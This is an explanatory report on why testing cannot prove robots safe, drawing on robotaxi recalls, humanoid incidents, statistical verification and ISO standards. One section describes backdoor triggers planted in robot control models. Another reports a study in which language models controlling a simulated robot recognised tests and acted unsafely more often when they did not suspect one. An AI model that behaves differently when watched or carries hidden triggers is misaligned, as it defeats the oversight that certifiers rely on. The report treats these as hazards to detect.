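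Dejavu works best for small updates. If the new policy often does things the old one almost never did, the weights become huge. If the old policy always responds to a situation in the same way, as many trained networks do, its records contain nothing about the alternatives. Tangri and Calliess also assume that the environment stays the same, though they acknowledge that it changes over time for many working systems.

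### Verifying an operating region

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, verify a policy only for a stated region of starting states, a limited form of operating domain. They worked with a cart that balances a pole and a drone with four rotors. Each starting state is a set of numbers such as position, angle and speed, with four numbers for the cart and twelve for the drone.

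The procedure begins with a small region in which a simplified mathematical model guarantees safety. A program trains a policy there and tests it on random simulated scenarios. If the policy breaks a safety rule or performs worse than guaranteed in any scenario, the program adds that scenario to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the verification. If the program finds no failures, it enlarges the region and repeats the process.

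If a policy passes, it violates its requirements in at most 1% of simulated scenarios, with 99% confidence. A test that allows no failures needs 459 runs to establish this. The 99% applies to each round of verification separately, so the chance of wrongly passing a policy grows over repeated rounds. With 50 rounds, it could reach 39%. Dejavu's shared allowance prevents this kind of build-up.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically guaranteed one for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. Assuming these figures refer to volume, the number of dimensions explains most of the difference between them. Stretching a region by 57% in every direction makes it about six times as large in four dimensions and about 224 times as large in twelve.

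The final policies also worked on physical machines. They balanced the pole from starting points up to 28 centimetres off centre and flew the drone between waypoints in an indoor cage, with and without a powerful fan on. The controller based on the simplified model failed to fly the drone with the fan on. The results are encouraging, but there were too few experiments to bound a failure rate on the real machines.

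Some policies that passed verification at the start of the process did badly later. One failed to keep the pole balanced. Both early drone policies failed to complete their course in a more detailed simulator, and one of them crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region indicates a better policy. That may be right, but the failures also show that a 99% guarantee from one simulator may not hold in another, unless the later tests took the machines outside their small verified regions.

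A 1% limit would be far too high for the warehouse. If each scenario lasted a minute, the limit would allow 600,000 failures per million hours. More simulated runs could lower the limit, but the guarantee would still cover only simulated scenarios. Curcio and colleagues leave a closer link to real-world guarantees for future work.

### Assumptions that get below the limit

If a robot completes n trials without injuring anyone, none of these methods can show that its real injury rate is below 3/n unless the tester assumes something that the trials don't establish.

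One option is to assume a maximum error for the simulator. Suppose its prediction of how close the robot comes to a person is never wrong by more than 6 centimetres. Every real collision then corresponds to a simulated run in which the robot hits the person or passes within 6 centimetres. If the tester counts all of those runs as injuries, no injury is missed, and simulation alone can show that the injury rate is low enough. But paired trials can't prove that the error never exceeds 6 centimetres. A thousand trials without a larger error show only that larger errors occur less than 0.3% of the time, and all the injuries could fall within that 0.3%. The tester has to derive the limit from physics, which can bound the error in simulating the robot's braking but not the error in simulating a worker who steps in front of it.

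The tester could instead assume that the simulator reproduces at least 90% of real injuries. The real rate would then be at most the simulated rate divided by 0.9. To establish the 90% figure with 95% confidence, the tester would need 29 real injuries, all reproduced by the simulator. At the target rate, that many injuries would take 29 million hours to occur. The tester could use bumps and near misses, which are much more common, or stage collisions with a dummy in a laboratory, but would then have to assume that the simulator reproduces serious injuries at least as well as minor ones.

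A prior belief can also reduce the number of physical trials needed, as in the earlier Bayesian example, and a simulation could partly justify that belief. The confidence the simulation justifies then depends on the assessor's judgement of the simulator, which no number of simulated runs can check.

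## Which failures can testing not rule out?

A robot can pass all its trials and still injure somebody because there were too few trials, nobody tested the dangerous situation, the software or the building changed afterwards, or the system behaved differently during the test. Accident reports and recalls document several of these gaps, and better tests would have closed some of them.

### Hazards that nobody tested for

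On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet down the street. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the crash from an outside investigation that Cruise paid for.

A human driver in the next lane struck the woman first, at 21.7 mph, and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi's software had tracked both her and the other car, but it could not represent a collision between them, and it lost track of her during the impact. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and braked to a stop. The software then classified the crash as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over. The taxi moved off almost at once, without waiting for the remote staff it had just contacted,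 and reached 7.7 mph with her underneath. Her legs were partly visible to a side camera throughout.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman's longer analysis, points out that Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to make crashes safer. An engineer who tested it by bumping the side of the car would have seen it work. To find the fault, the engineer would have had to think of a person lying under the car after the software had lost track of them. Cruise staff at first called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman thinks it was quite foreseeable that a car would knock a pedestrian into another lane, and that a proper hazard analysis would have required some response, such as slowing down near an imminent collision. He adds that outsiders don't know whether Cruise missed this risk or identified and accepted it.

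Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that it could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of 3/p, ruling out a fault that rare takes 30 million to 300 million miles of driving without such a collision. Cruise also had few real examples of what its cars did after hitting someone. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation, its *ODI Resume* (2025) listed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, but only five collisions.

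Once Cruise knew what to look for, its engineers took about three weeks to work out when the fault could recur, using simulations and record searches. Cruise says its updated software would have kept the car still. Testers can therefore catch many hazards like this one if someone lists the scenario or a search program can generate it. They should be especially suspicious of fallback manoeuvres, which are meant to be safe but may not be, depending on where people are. Mint reports that Neura Robotics, a German company, designed its 176-pound humanoid to collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance. That should protect someone standing a metre away, but testers should also check whether it could injure a worker kneeling at its feet.

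No test can show that the list of hazards is complete, but testers can estimate how incomplete it is. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method for this out of their wartime codebreaking. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If the warehouse robots have failed 200 times, and 12 types of failure have occurred only once, the next failure has about a 6% chance of being new. The estimate doesn't show how serious a new failure would be, which could range from a dropped box to a crushed foot. It also holds only for the conditions in which the first 200 failures occurred.

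### Known situations that the robot handles wrongly

Drivers in Texas have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and any list of driving hazards would include this. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

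Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo links the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions.

Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations when Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted. Waymo had refused to stop at a meeting in November, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

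At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A fix that kept the car from moving off on its own could not have prevented this.

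Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that investigators soon began looking at another violation, from 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and police can only cite a car if somebody records the violation. The Austin bus in the NTSB's case had cameras that film passing cars. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations, which may reflect how the cars behaved there or how closely anyone was monitoring them.

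The recall may well have corrected the fault it named, but the cars still did not stop reliably for school buses, at least until the spring of 2026. To find out how reliable they are now, an outsider would need to know how often they encounter a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for that number, along with every relevant test and simulation. For example, handling 3,000 stopped buses in a row correctly would rule out a violation rate above one in a thousand.

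Waymo could probably have caught the original fault before release by running the old and new software through the same simulated bus stops and comparing the results. To test for mistakes like the remote assistant's, Waymo could have remote staff answer realistic requests under time pressure. This would measure how often they answer wrongly, but Waymo would still have to decide what the car should do after a wrong answer.

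### Changes after the test

A separate part of Waymo's software, not the prediction method changed in August, kept cars from blocking buses. That part had been there before without causing this behaviour, and a test of the new prediction method alone could have missed the problem. The same can happen with hardware. If the warehouse operator fits a gripper that is 20 centimetres longer, the gripper may pass all its own tests, but a robot that used to stay half a metre from people will now stay only 30 centimetres away unless somebody also changes the software.

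How much of the old evidence is still valid after an update depends on how much the robot's behaviour has changed. Koopman's proposal to reset the odometer after major updates discards all of it. An operator could try to keep some of it by replaying the fleet's records to see where the new policy would act differently. Suppose the new policy acts differently in 1% of working hours and exactly as before in the rest. Any increase in injuries must then come from that 1%. To show that the update adds no more than 0.5 injuries per million hours overall, the operator has to show that the changed hours produce fewer than 50 injuries per million. This takes 60,000 changed hours without an injury. A hundred robots could log them in 25 days if the operator could stage those situations back to back, but it would take 6 million hours of ordinary work to produce them.

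The saving depends on assumptions that are hard to check. A replay shows only the first decision that differs, because after that the robot and the people around it would be in positions the records don't contain. The two policies may also differ in scenes that nobody has recorded. And a retrained network rarely produces exactly the same outputs as before, so somebody has to decide which differences are too small to matter.

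### Conditions and people that change

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. The recall covers software dating to March 2022, so the fault had apparently gone unnoticed through four years of driving and most of Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Flooded fast roads are presumably rare in Phoenix and San Francisco, where Waymo drove many of those miles.

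This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions tested and those met in use. Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operating domain. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that might be flooded. This approach works for conditions that an operator can predict. A warehouse manager can keep robots off a wet floor, but has much less control over how people behave around them.

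People sometimes treat a robot in ways that no test script includes. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer tried to shake hands with a humanoid and then shoved it when it didn't respond. The robot advanced on him, kicking and swiping, until staff held it back, according to Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026). Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) lists its programming, its contact sensors and a remote operator as possible causes. Testers could now add a shove to the script, but another customer may do something else that the script doesn't include.

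Habits are harder to test because they develop in response to the robot. Suppose that during the warehouse trial, workers step within half a metre of a moving robot once every 100 hours. After a year without accidents, they have stopped worrying and do it once every 10 hours. If all the injuries happen during these close passes, the injury rate rises tenfold even though the robot hasn't changed. A fleet that caused half the permitted number of injuries in the trial would now cause five times the permitted number. A longer trial would show some of this change. Deliberately careless actors could show how the robot reacts to carelessness, but not how careless real workers will become.

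### Wear, long operation and large fleets

Some faults appear only after a machine has run for a long time. In February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the battery's clock. The software counted time in tenths of a second, and converting each count introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. The clock was off by 0.03 seconds after eight hours and by 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. The larger error shifted the radar's search area by more than half a kilometre. Repeated daily tests would not have found this fault if the system was restarted every morning.

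Mechanical wear creates a similar problem for fleet trials. The usual arithmetic counts 3 million hours as the same evidence no matter how many robots share them, which is correct only if a robot's failure rate doesn't change with age. To reach that total, a hundred warehouse robots would each run for 30,000 hours, long enough for many brakes and joints to wear out. Hyundai's planned fleet of 25,000 Atlas humanoids would reach it after 120 hours each, too early to reveal a part that starts to fail at 4,000 hours.

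Engineers can find many faults caused by ageing by running a few robots until they break, or by fitting worn brakes and old batteries to test robots. Ageing is harder to speed up when it involves several slow processes at once, such as dust getting into a joint as its seal hardens.

Other faults appear only when many robots operate at once. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. A test with one car at one dark junction could show whether that car gets through, but not what happens to a city's traffic when many cars stop at the same time.

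A small pilot can also miss faults that occur only when robots interact. Ten robots form 45 possible pairs, while a hundred form 4,950, so the full fleet has 110 times as many pairs that could trigger a fault by meeting in a narrow aisle. Simulation helps because it is easy to add more robots, but the workers who have to find a way around a jam are still hard to simulate.

### Deliberate interference

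A model can work normally in every test and still contain a hidden trigger. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), a sponsored article by the security company VicOne, describes experiments in which researchers tampered with models that control robots. The models mostly did their tasks as usual until a particular object or pattern appeared, and then moved the robot differently. VicOne sells tests for such attacks, and the article gives no example of an attack on a deployed robot. But the experiments show why ordinary trials are poor evidence against sabotage.

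Testing can't rule out deliberate attacks, because a failure rate describes conditions that arise by chance, and an attacker can choose when they arise. Suppose a trigger, meaning an object, pattern or phrase that makes the robot fail, would appear in the warehouse by accident once in a billion hours. Three million hours of testing without a failure would give a fair idea of the risk of an accident, but wouldn't show what happens when somebody puts the trigger there on purpose. Testers can't feasibly try every possible trigger. They can try known types of attack, and developers can control who supplies the training data and who can change the model. Robots that share software may share a vulnerability, so a successful attack could affect a whole fleet at once.

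### Systems fitted to the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a proven case of a machine that behaved differently during a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

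A developer can also fit a robot to a test without cheating. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a policy, each of which would succeed in 90% of ordinary scenes, and tries them all on the same 100 test scenes. By luck alone, the best version will score about 95% on average. If the company then studies the failures and retrains on similar scenes, the score will rise further, even if the robot has not become better at its job. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may also misrank a policy that exploits a flaw in the simulation, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models.

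A language model controlling a robot may recognise that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026) measured this in models that controlled a simulated robot through hazardous tasks. Among episodes with readable reasoning, the model suspected a test in 6% of those where it acted step by step and saw the results, and in 19% of those where it answered only once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the episodes with suspicion. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries showed none, and OpenAI's models returned too little reasoning to tell.

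DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and the model recognised 6% of tests, the measured unsafe rate would be 38.1% instead of 39%. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be 24%, but the rate in use could be 39%. Suspicion may not be the cause, however, because an obviously staged hazard may be easier both to recognise as a test and to avoid. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, and in one episode a model concluded that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

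This evidence comes from a simulated robot. No comparable result for a physical robot seems to have been published, so for now a certifier should worry more about developers tuning to known scenes. Testing on scenes the developer has never seen is a good defence against tuning, but a weaker one against a controller that recognises tests in general, because the new scenes may still look like tests. Comparing the robot's behaviour in the test with its behaviour at work, as the West Virginia researchers did with the cars, would help with both problems.

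### Humanoid accidents in public

Humanoid makers told Mint in June 2026 that they knew of no one their robots had seriously injured or killed. Many smaller incidents have happened, most of them at shows and demonstrations. In November 2025, for example, the Russian humanoid AIdol fell on stage at its unveiling in Moscow. The table lists incidents from 2026 described by Infobae, Adevărul and Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026).

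| Date in 2026 | What happened | What is known of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | A Unitree robot kicked its operator in the groin during a demonstration | No specific cause reported |
| 21 March | A Unitree robot spun round at a show in Shaanxi, China, and hit a boy in the face | No specific cause reported |
| May | A robot dancing in Shenzhen stumbled, recovered, and fell in the same spot | It stumbled over a step, but nobody has explained why it failed to adjust |
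| September | A robot kicked its developer during a demonstration in China and knocked the remote control out of his hand | No specific cause reported |
| 22 October | Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a side flip | Possibly too much force on a leg joint |

The explanation for the H2-X's failure comes from a trade publication, not the manufacturer. Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026) relays the publication's view that a landing can put thousands of newtons through a leg, and that adjusting the robot's posture a fraction of a second late could overload a joint. Unitree had not commented at that point.

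Infobae attributes incidents like these to technical faults or programming errors but identifies a specific fault in almost none of its cases. Without the robots' logs, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a trained policy made a mistake, a sensor failed, or an operator pressed the wrong button. The incidents also can't be used to calculate an injury rate, because nobody has published how many hours humanoids spend performing near people. And the behavior of a robot that follows set choreography in front of a crowd is weak evidence of how one that carries boxes will behave.

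The September kick suggests testing whether the operator can still stop the robot during an accident. If the developer also relied on the remote control to stop the robot, the accident disabled that safeguard. A tester who checks the stop button while standing at a desk would miss this failure.

The accident with the clearest cause in Infobae's list involved an industrial robot, not a humanoid. In 2021, the robot pinned an engineer at Tesla's factory in Austin and dug its metal claws into his back and arm while he was programming nearby machines. An official report found that somebody had forgotten to switch off one of three robots. Testing the robot's performance could not have prevented that mistake, but a trial of the maintenance procedure with distracted staff might have shown how easily it could happen.

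### Is emergent harm a separate problem?

In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) divide harm into two types. Deterministic harm has a traceable cause, such as a failed sensor or an overheated brake, and engineers can often reproduce and anticipate it. Emergent harm comes from interactions between parts that each work as designed. Their examples include warehouse robots that block one another and delivery robots that change how pedestrians move through a city. They argue that emergent harm is much harder to predict, but that developers can prepare for it by generating large amounts of simulated data.

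The distinction between deterministic and emergent failures is useful for the warehouse jam, which testing robots one at a time would never reveal. But it treats whether a part broke and whether anyone could have predicted the harm as one question, when the answers can differ. In the school-bus recall, the feature for not blocking buses worked roughly as its designers intended, and the harm came from its interaction with the new prediction method, which makes the failure emergent. Yet Waymo's engineers traced it within weeks, and a simulated bus stop could probably have reproduced it, which makes it deterministic too. The Cruise crash also fits both types. It involved two vehicles, a pedestrian and a safety manoeuvre, but Cruise could afterwards identify the misclassification that set off the manoeuvre.

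Odinokov and Yavorskiy suggest simulating years of contact between robots and pedestrians in a few hours. But checking that the simulated pedestrians change their habits as real ones do would require observing real pedestrians for a long time. Their process could also miss hazards that nobody listed, because it starts from a list of things to protect, and engineers then write out hazard scenarios with causes and effects. They report no experiment, and their worked example addresses an entirely predictable harm. It is a sensible rule that a robot in a kindergarten must place objects at least 10 centimetres from the edge of a table, so that passing children don't knock them off.

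A tester would do better to ask whether running the right scene would reveal the failure. It would for the robot jam, the bus stop and the pedestrian under the car, but no single scene would show workers becoming careless over a year.

### People get licences after short tests

A common reply is that society doesn't ask people for such proof. A new driver takes a test that lasts less than an hour, and a new forklift operator may need only a few days of training. Neither has shown a low rate of deaths or been tested on floods, power failures or a pedestrian under the car. Passing a test also doesn't make people obey the rules afterwards. Five human drivers drove past the same Austin bus on 12 January, and School Bus Fleet notes that humans account for the vast majority of the thousands of violations there. People also recognise when they are being tested, and drive more carefully with an examiner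 in the car.

This is a fair argument against demanding certainty from robots, but a driving test can be short because we already have so much evidence about people. The examiner knows that nearly all applicants can recognise a person lying in the road, understand that running them over is terrible, and would get out to check after feeling a strange bump. The test only has to check the skills that applicants might lack. In the Bayesian calculation, the examiner starts with high confidence and has good grounds for it. A certifier has no comparable grounds for confidence in a new policy, which may pass a harder test than any human does and still fail at something almost no human applicant would get wrong.

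Wrongly passing a robot's policy also has different consequences from wrongly passing a person, because many robots can run the same policy. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe candidates. If 100 of 10,000 human applicants are unsafe, about five of them will get a licence. If one unsafe policy passes and runs on 10,000 robots, all 10,000 are unsafe.

People and robots each have advantages in correcting mistakes they make after the test. Austin's school police told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend once they get a ticket, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing buses while the company paid each fine on time. But Waymo installed its fix in all 3,067 affected cars in 12 days, and no police force could change the habits of that many human drivers so quickly.

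The comparison with human licensing works best for a light, slow robot that does one job, gets few updates, and closely resembles machines with a long track record. A short test could be reasonable for such a robot because most of the evidence would already exist, as it does for a human applicant. The comparison is weakest for a heavy humanoid with a newly trained policy, particularly if the maker plans to deploy thousands of copies and retrain them every month.

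## What do current standards and laws require of robot testing?

The main robot safety standards require manufacturers to assess the risks, build in safeguards and show that the safeguards work. They limit forces, distances and the failure rates of protective electronics, but a robot can be certified under them without anyone having measured how often it injures people.

Most of these standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and following them is voluntary. Manufacturers in Europe can follow them as one way to meet the legal requirements for machinery, according to the edition of the main robot standard published by CEN (2025), a European standards body. Carole Franklin, who heads standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that companies do have to comply once a customer or regulator demands certification.

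### Industrial robots

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is for manufacturers and covers the robot by itself. Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that turn a robot into a working installation, and covers the whole application, including the gripper, the program and the objects the robot handles. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be checked for safe work beside people. For example, the same arm might be safe when it handles a box of paper tissues but dangerous when it handles a hot metal bolt.

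Without a fence, an integrator has two main ways to protect people. One is to make the robot slow or stop before anyone can reach it. Suppose an arm moves at 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.2 seconds. It travels 0.4 metres in that time, while a worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.48 metres. The arm therefore has to detect the worker at least 0.88 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor errors. Part 1 gives a method for measuring stopping time and distance, and Part 2 gives rules for calculating the separation.

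The other way is to allow contact but limit how hard it can be. ISO sets separate limits for a person who is clamped and one who is pushed but can move away, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

A simple model shows how demanding a force limit can be. Treat the worker's body as a spring of stiffness k. If the robot has mass m_R and the part of the body it hits has mass m_H, the peak force at speed v is

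F = v√(μk), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

If a 160-kilogram robot hits a worker's 40-kilogram torso and the contact stiffness is 20,000 newtons per metre (illustrative values, not ISO's), the force is 800 newtons for every metre per second of speed, or 1,200 newtons at the robot's normal speed of 1.5 metres per second. A 300-newton limit would restrict the robot to 0.375 metres per second near people, a quarter of its normal speed. If a shelf behind the worker stopped the torso from moving away, the calculation would use the robot's full mass, and the force at 1.5 metres per second would be about 2,700 newtons.

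Contact limits partly avoid the statistical problem of rare injuries. If no possible contact can seriously hurt anyone, the frequency of contacts matters much less, and testers don't need 3 million hours of trials to measure it. But the integrator has to identify every kind of contact that could occur, including contact with whatever the robot is carrying, and the robot has to slow down near people every time. ISO puts the limits in an annex that is guidance rather than a requirement, although the main text has a clause on validating them.

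### How reliable a safeguard has to be

ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of safety functions, the parts of a machine whose only task is to prevent harm. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes the current edition. For each function, such as a protective stop, the designer must specify what triggers it, what it must do, how quickly, and how reliable it must be. Reliability is graded in five performance levels. The table shows the failure rates for each level, from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and what they would mean for the 100 warehouse robots, which together log 500,000 hours a year.

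| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, for one safety function | Dangerous failures per year in the warehouse fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 5 to 50 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 to 5 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 to 0.05 |

The required level depends on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. In the warehouse, injuries could be serious and people are near the robots all day. The protective stop therefore needs level d if workers can usually get out of the way, and level e if they can't.

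Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, lists five factors for deciding this. Trained staff and a good chance of dodging the robots would count in the warehouse's favour, while the robots' medium speed and complicated work would count against it. The fifth is whether people notice the hazard. If workers would notice an approaching robot less than half the time, three factors count against the warehouse and it needs level e. If they would notice it at least half the time, the assessor can choose either level. The estimate of how often workers would notice a robot can therefore change the permitted failure rate tenfold.

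Engineers calculate the failure rate instead of waiting to observe it. They use the reliability of the components, the layout of the circuits and the share of faults that automatic checks detect. Suppose a part fails dangerously once every 100 years on average, or about 1.1 times per million hours. If automatic checks catch 90% of those failures in time, about 0.11 per million hours remain, which is within level d. This estimate ignores faults in the checks. More exact calculations use Markov models, which describe how a system moves between working and failed states. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) provides formulas for them.

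Designers still have to validate the result, and Pilz notes that analysis supplements testing rather than replacing it. But these tests mainly show whether the stop works as specified, and they wouldn't run long enough to confirm a failure rate of one per million hours.

#### Level d and the injury rate

The upper end of level d, one dangerous failure per million hours, measures something different from the warehouse's target of one serious injury per million hours. A dangerous failure leaves the protective stop unable to work, but this causes an injury only if the robot needs the stop before someone repairs it. People can also get hurt when nothing in the stop has failed.

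Suppose a robot needs its protective stop once every 100 hours to avoid seriously injuring someone. The stop fails dangerously 0.5 times per million hours, and a check after every 16 hours of operation reveals any failure. A failed stop then goes unnoticed for eight hours on average, and the chance that the robot needs it in that time is about 8%. Failed stops would therefore cause about 0.04 serious injuries per million hours.

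Now suppose that the stop's scanner, in perfect working order, misses one person in 10,000 because of dark clothing or an awkward posture. These misses alone would cause one serious injury per million hours, which is the most the target allows and 25 times as many as the failed stops cause. The calculated failure rate would not change, because no component has failed, so the manufacturer has to address these misses separately.

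### Robots that travel, fall over or meet the public

The warehouse robots have two arms on a mobile base. ISO 10218 covers them only in part, because it excludes workplaces open to the public and hazards from the base's movement. Other standards cover other machines, and several are still drafts.

| Machine | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm in a factory | ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 |
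| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Other mobile robots in closed workplaces | New ISO standard for industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| Legged or balancing robots in closed workplaces | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, due in 2028 |
| Service robots in homes and businesses | ISO 13482 | Published in 2014, replacement awaiting approval in June 2026 |

To certify the warehouse robots now, an integrator would have to combine the rules for arms with whatever rules best fit the base. ISO describes the working draft for industrial mobile robots as the first of a series, with a second part on how companies use the robots. Neither standard would cover the visiting school class, since both assume a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access.

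Standards have left a wider gap for robots that can't stay upright without power. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites, although companies were already using such robots. The committee avoided defining "humanoid" because, according to Franklin, the industry could not easily agree on how many arms, legs or wheels one has. It grouped together all robots that need active control to stay balanced, including four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels.

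Cutting the power is usually a safe response to a fault in a fixed arm, but it can make a two-legged robot fall, a risk Franklin says the new standard has to deal with. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish in about May 2028, which Franklin calls a quick schedule for a standard.

That may still be too late for the first uncaged humanoids. Koetsier forecast in June 2026 that they would leave their cages within 18 months, which would be about five months before the planned publication date. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, also covers only the robot itself. ISO intends to write a separate part on applications, which for ordinary industrial robots includes an integrator's check of the actual workplace. The draft excludes robots whose speed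 and direction a person controls at all times, so it might not cover a humanoid that an operator steers by remote control.

For service robots, the final draft of ISO's new edition of *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* bases its requirements on the conditions under which robots and people touch, and expands the information on the reliability of safety functions. It covers personal and commercial uses, but not industrial or medical ones. ISO registered the draft for formal approval in July 2025. Until the new edition is published, makers of robots for shops or homes must use the 2014 edition, which came out years before anyone sold a robot controlled by a large trained model.

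### AI inside a safety function

A neural network can control a robot's movements, or it can be part of the safety function that stops the robot. In a warehouse, for example, a trained policy might move the robot while a conventional scanner stops it if somebody comes too close. If a network instead decides from camera images whether a person is there, it is part of the safety function. ISO 13849-1 suits the conventional scanner much better than this network because, as DGUV points out, the standard's section on software has no specific requirements for AI.

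ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are preparing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, for both cases. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, it also covers using AI to design, develop or verify safety functions. Engineers are to use it alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification includes details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

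The specification is not finished. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application, and voting on its committee draft closed only in April 2026. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. Nemko, a testing and certification company, stresses that the report offers guidance and doesn't impose requirements. It therefore gives certifiers no fixed list of requirements for passing or failing a network that detects people.

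This matters because a camera and a network can recognise things that a simple scanner can't, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet. The calculation behind a performance level does little to show how often the network makes mistakes. Engineers can use data from similar parts to estimate how quickly a part will wear out, but a network's mistakes depend on the images it receives, so testers need a representative sample of the people and scenes the robot will encounter. Showing with 95% confidence that the network misses at most one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. This is feasible with recorded images, provided they resemble the scenes in the warehouse.

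### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer can still assess its own product and declare that it meets the legal requirements. The CE mark on such a machine is therefore the manufacturer's own statement and doesn't show that an outside laboratory has tested it.

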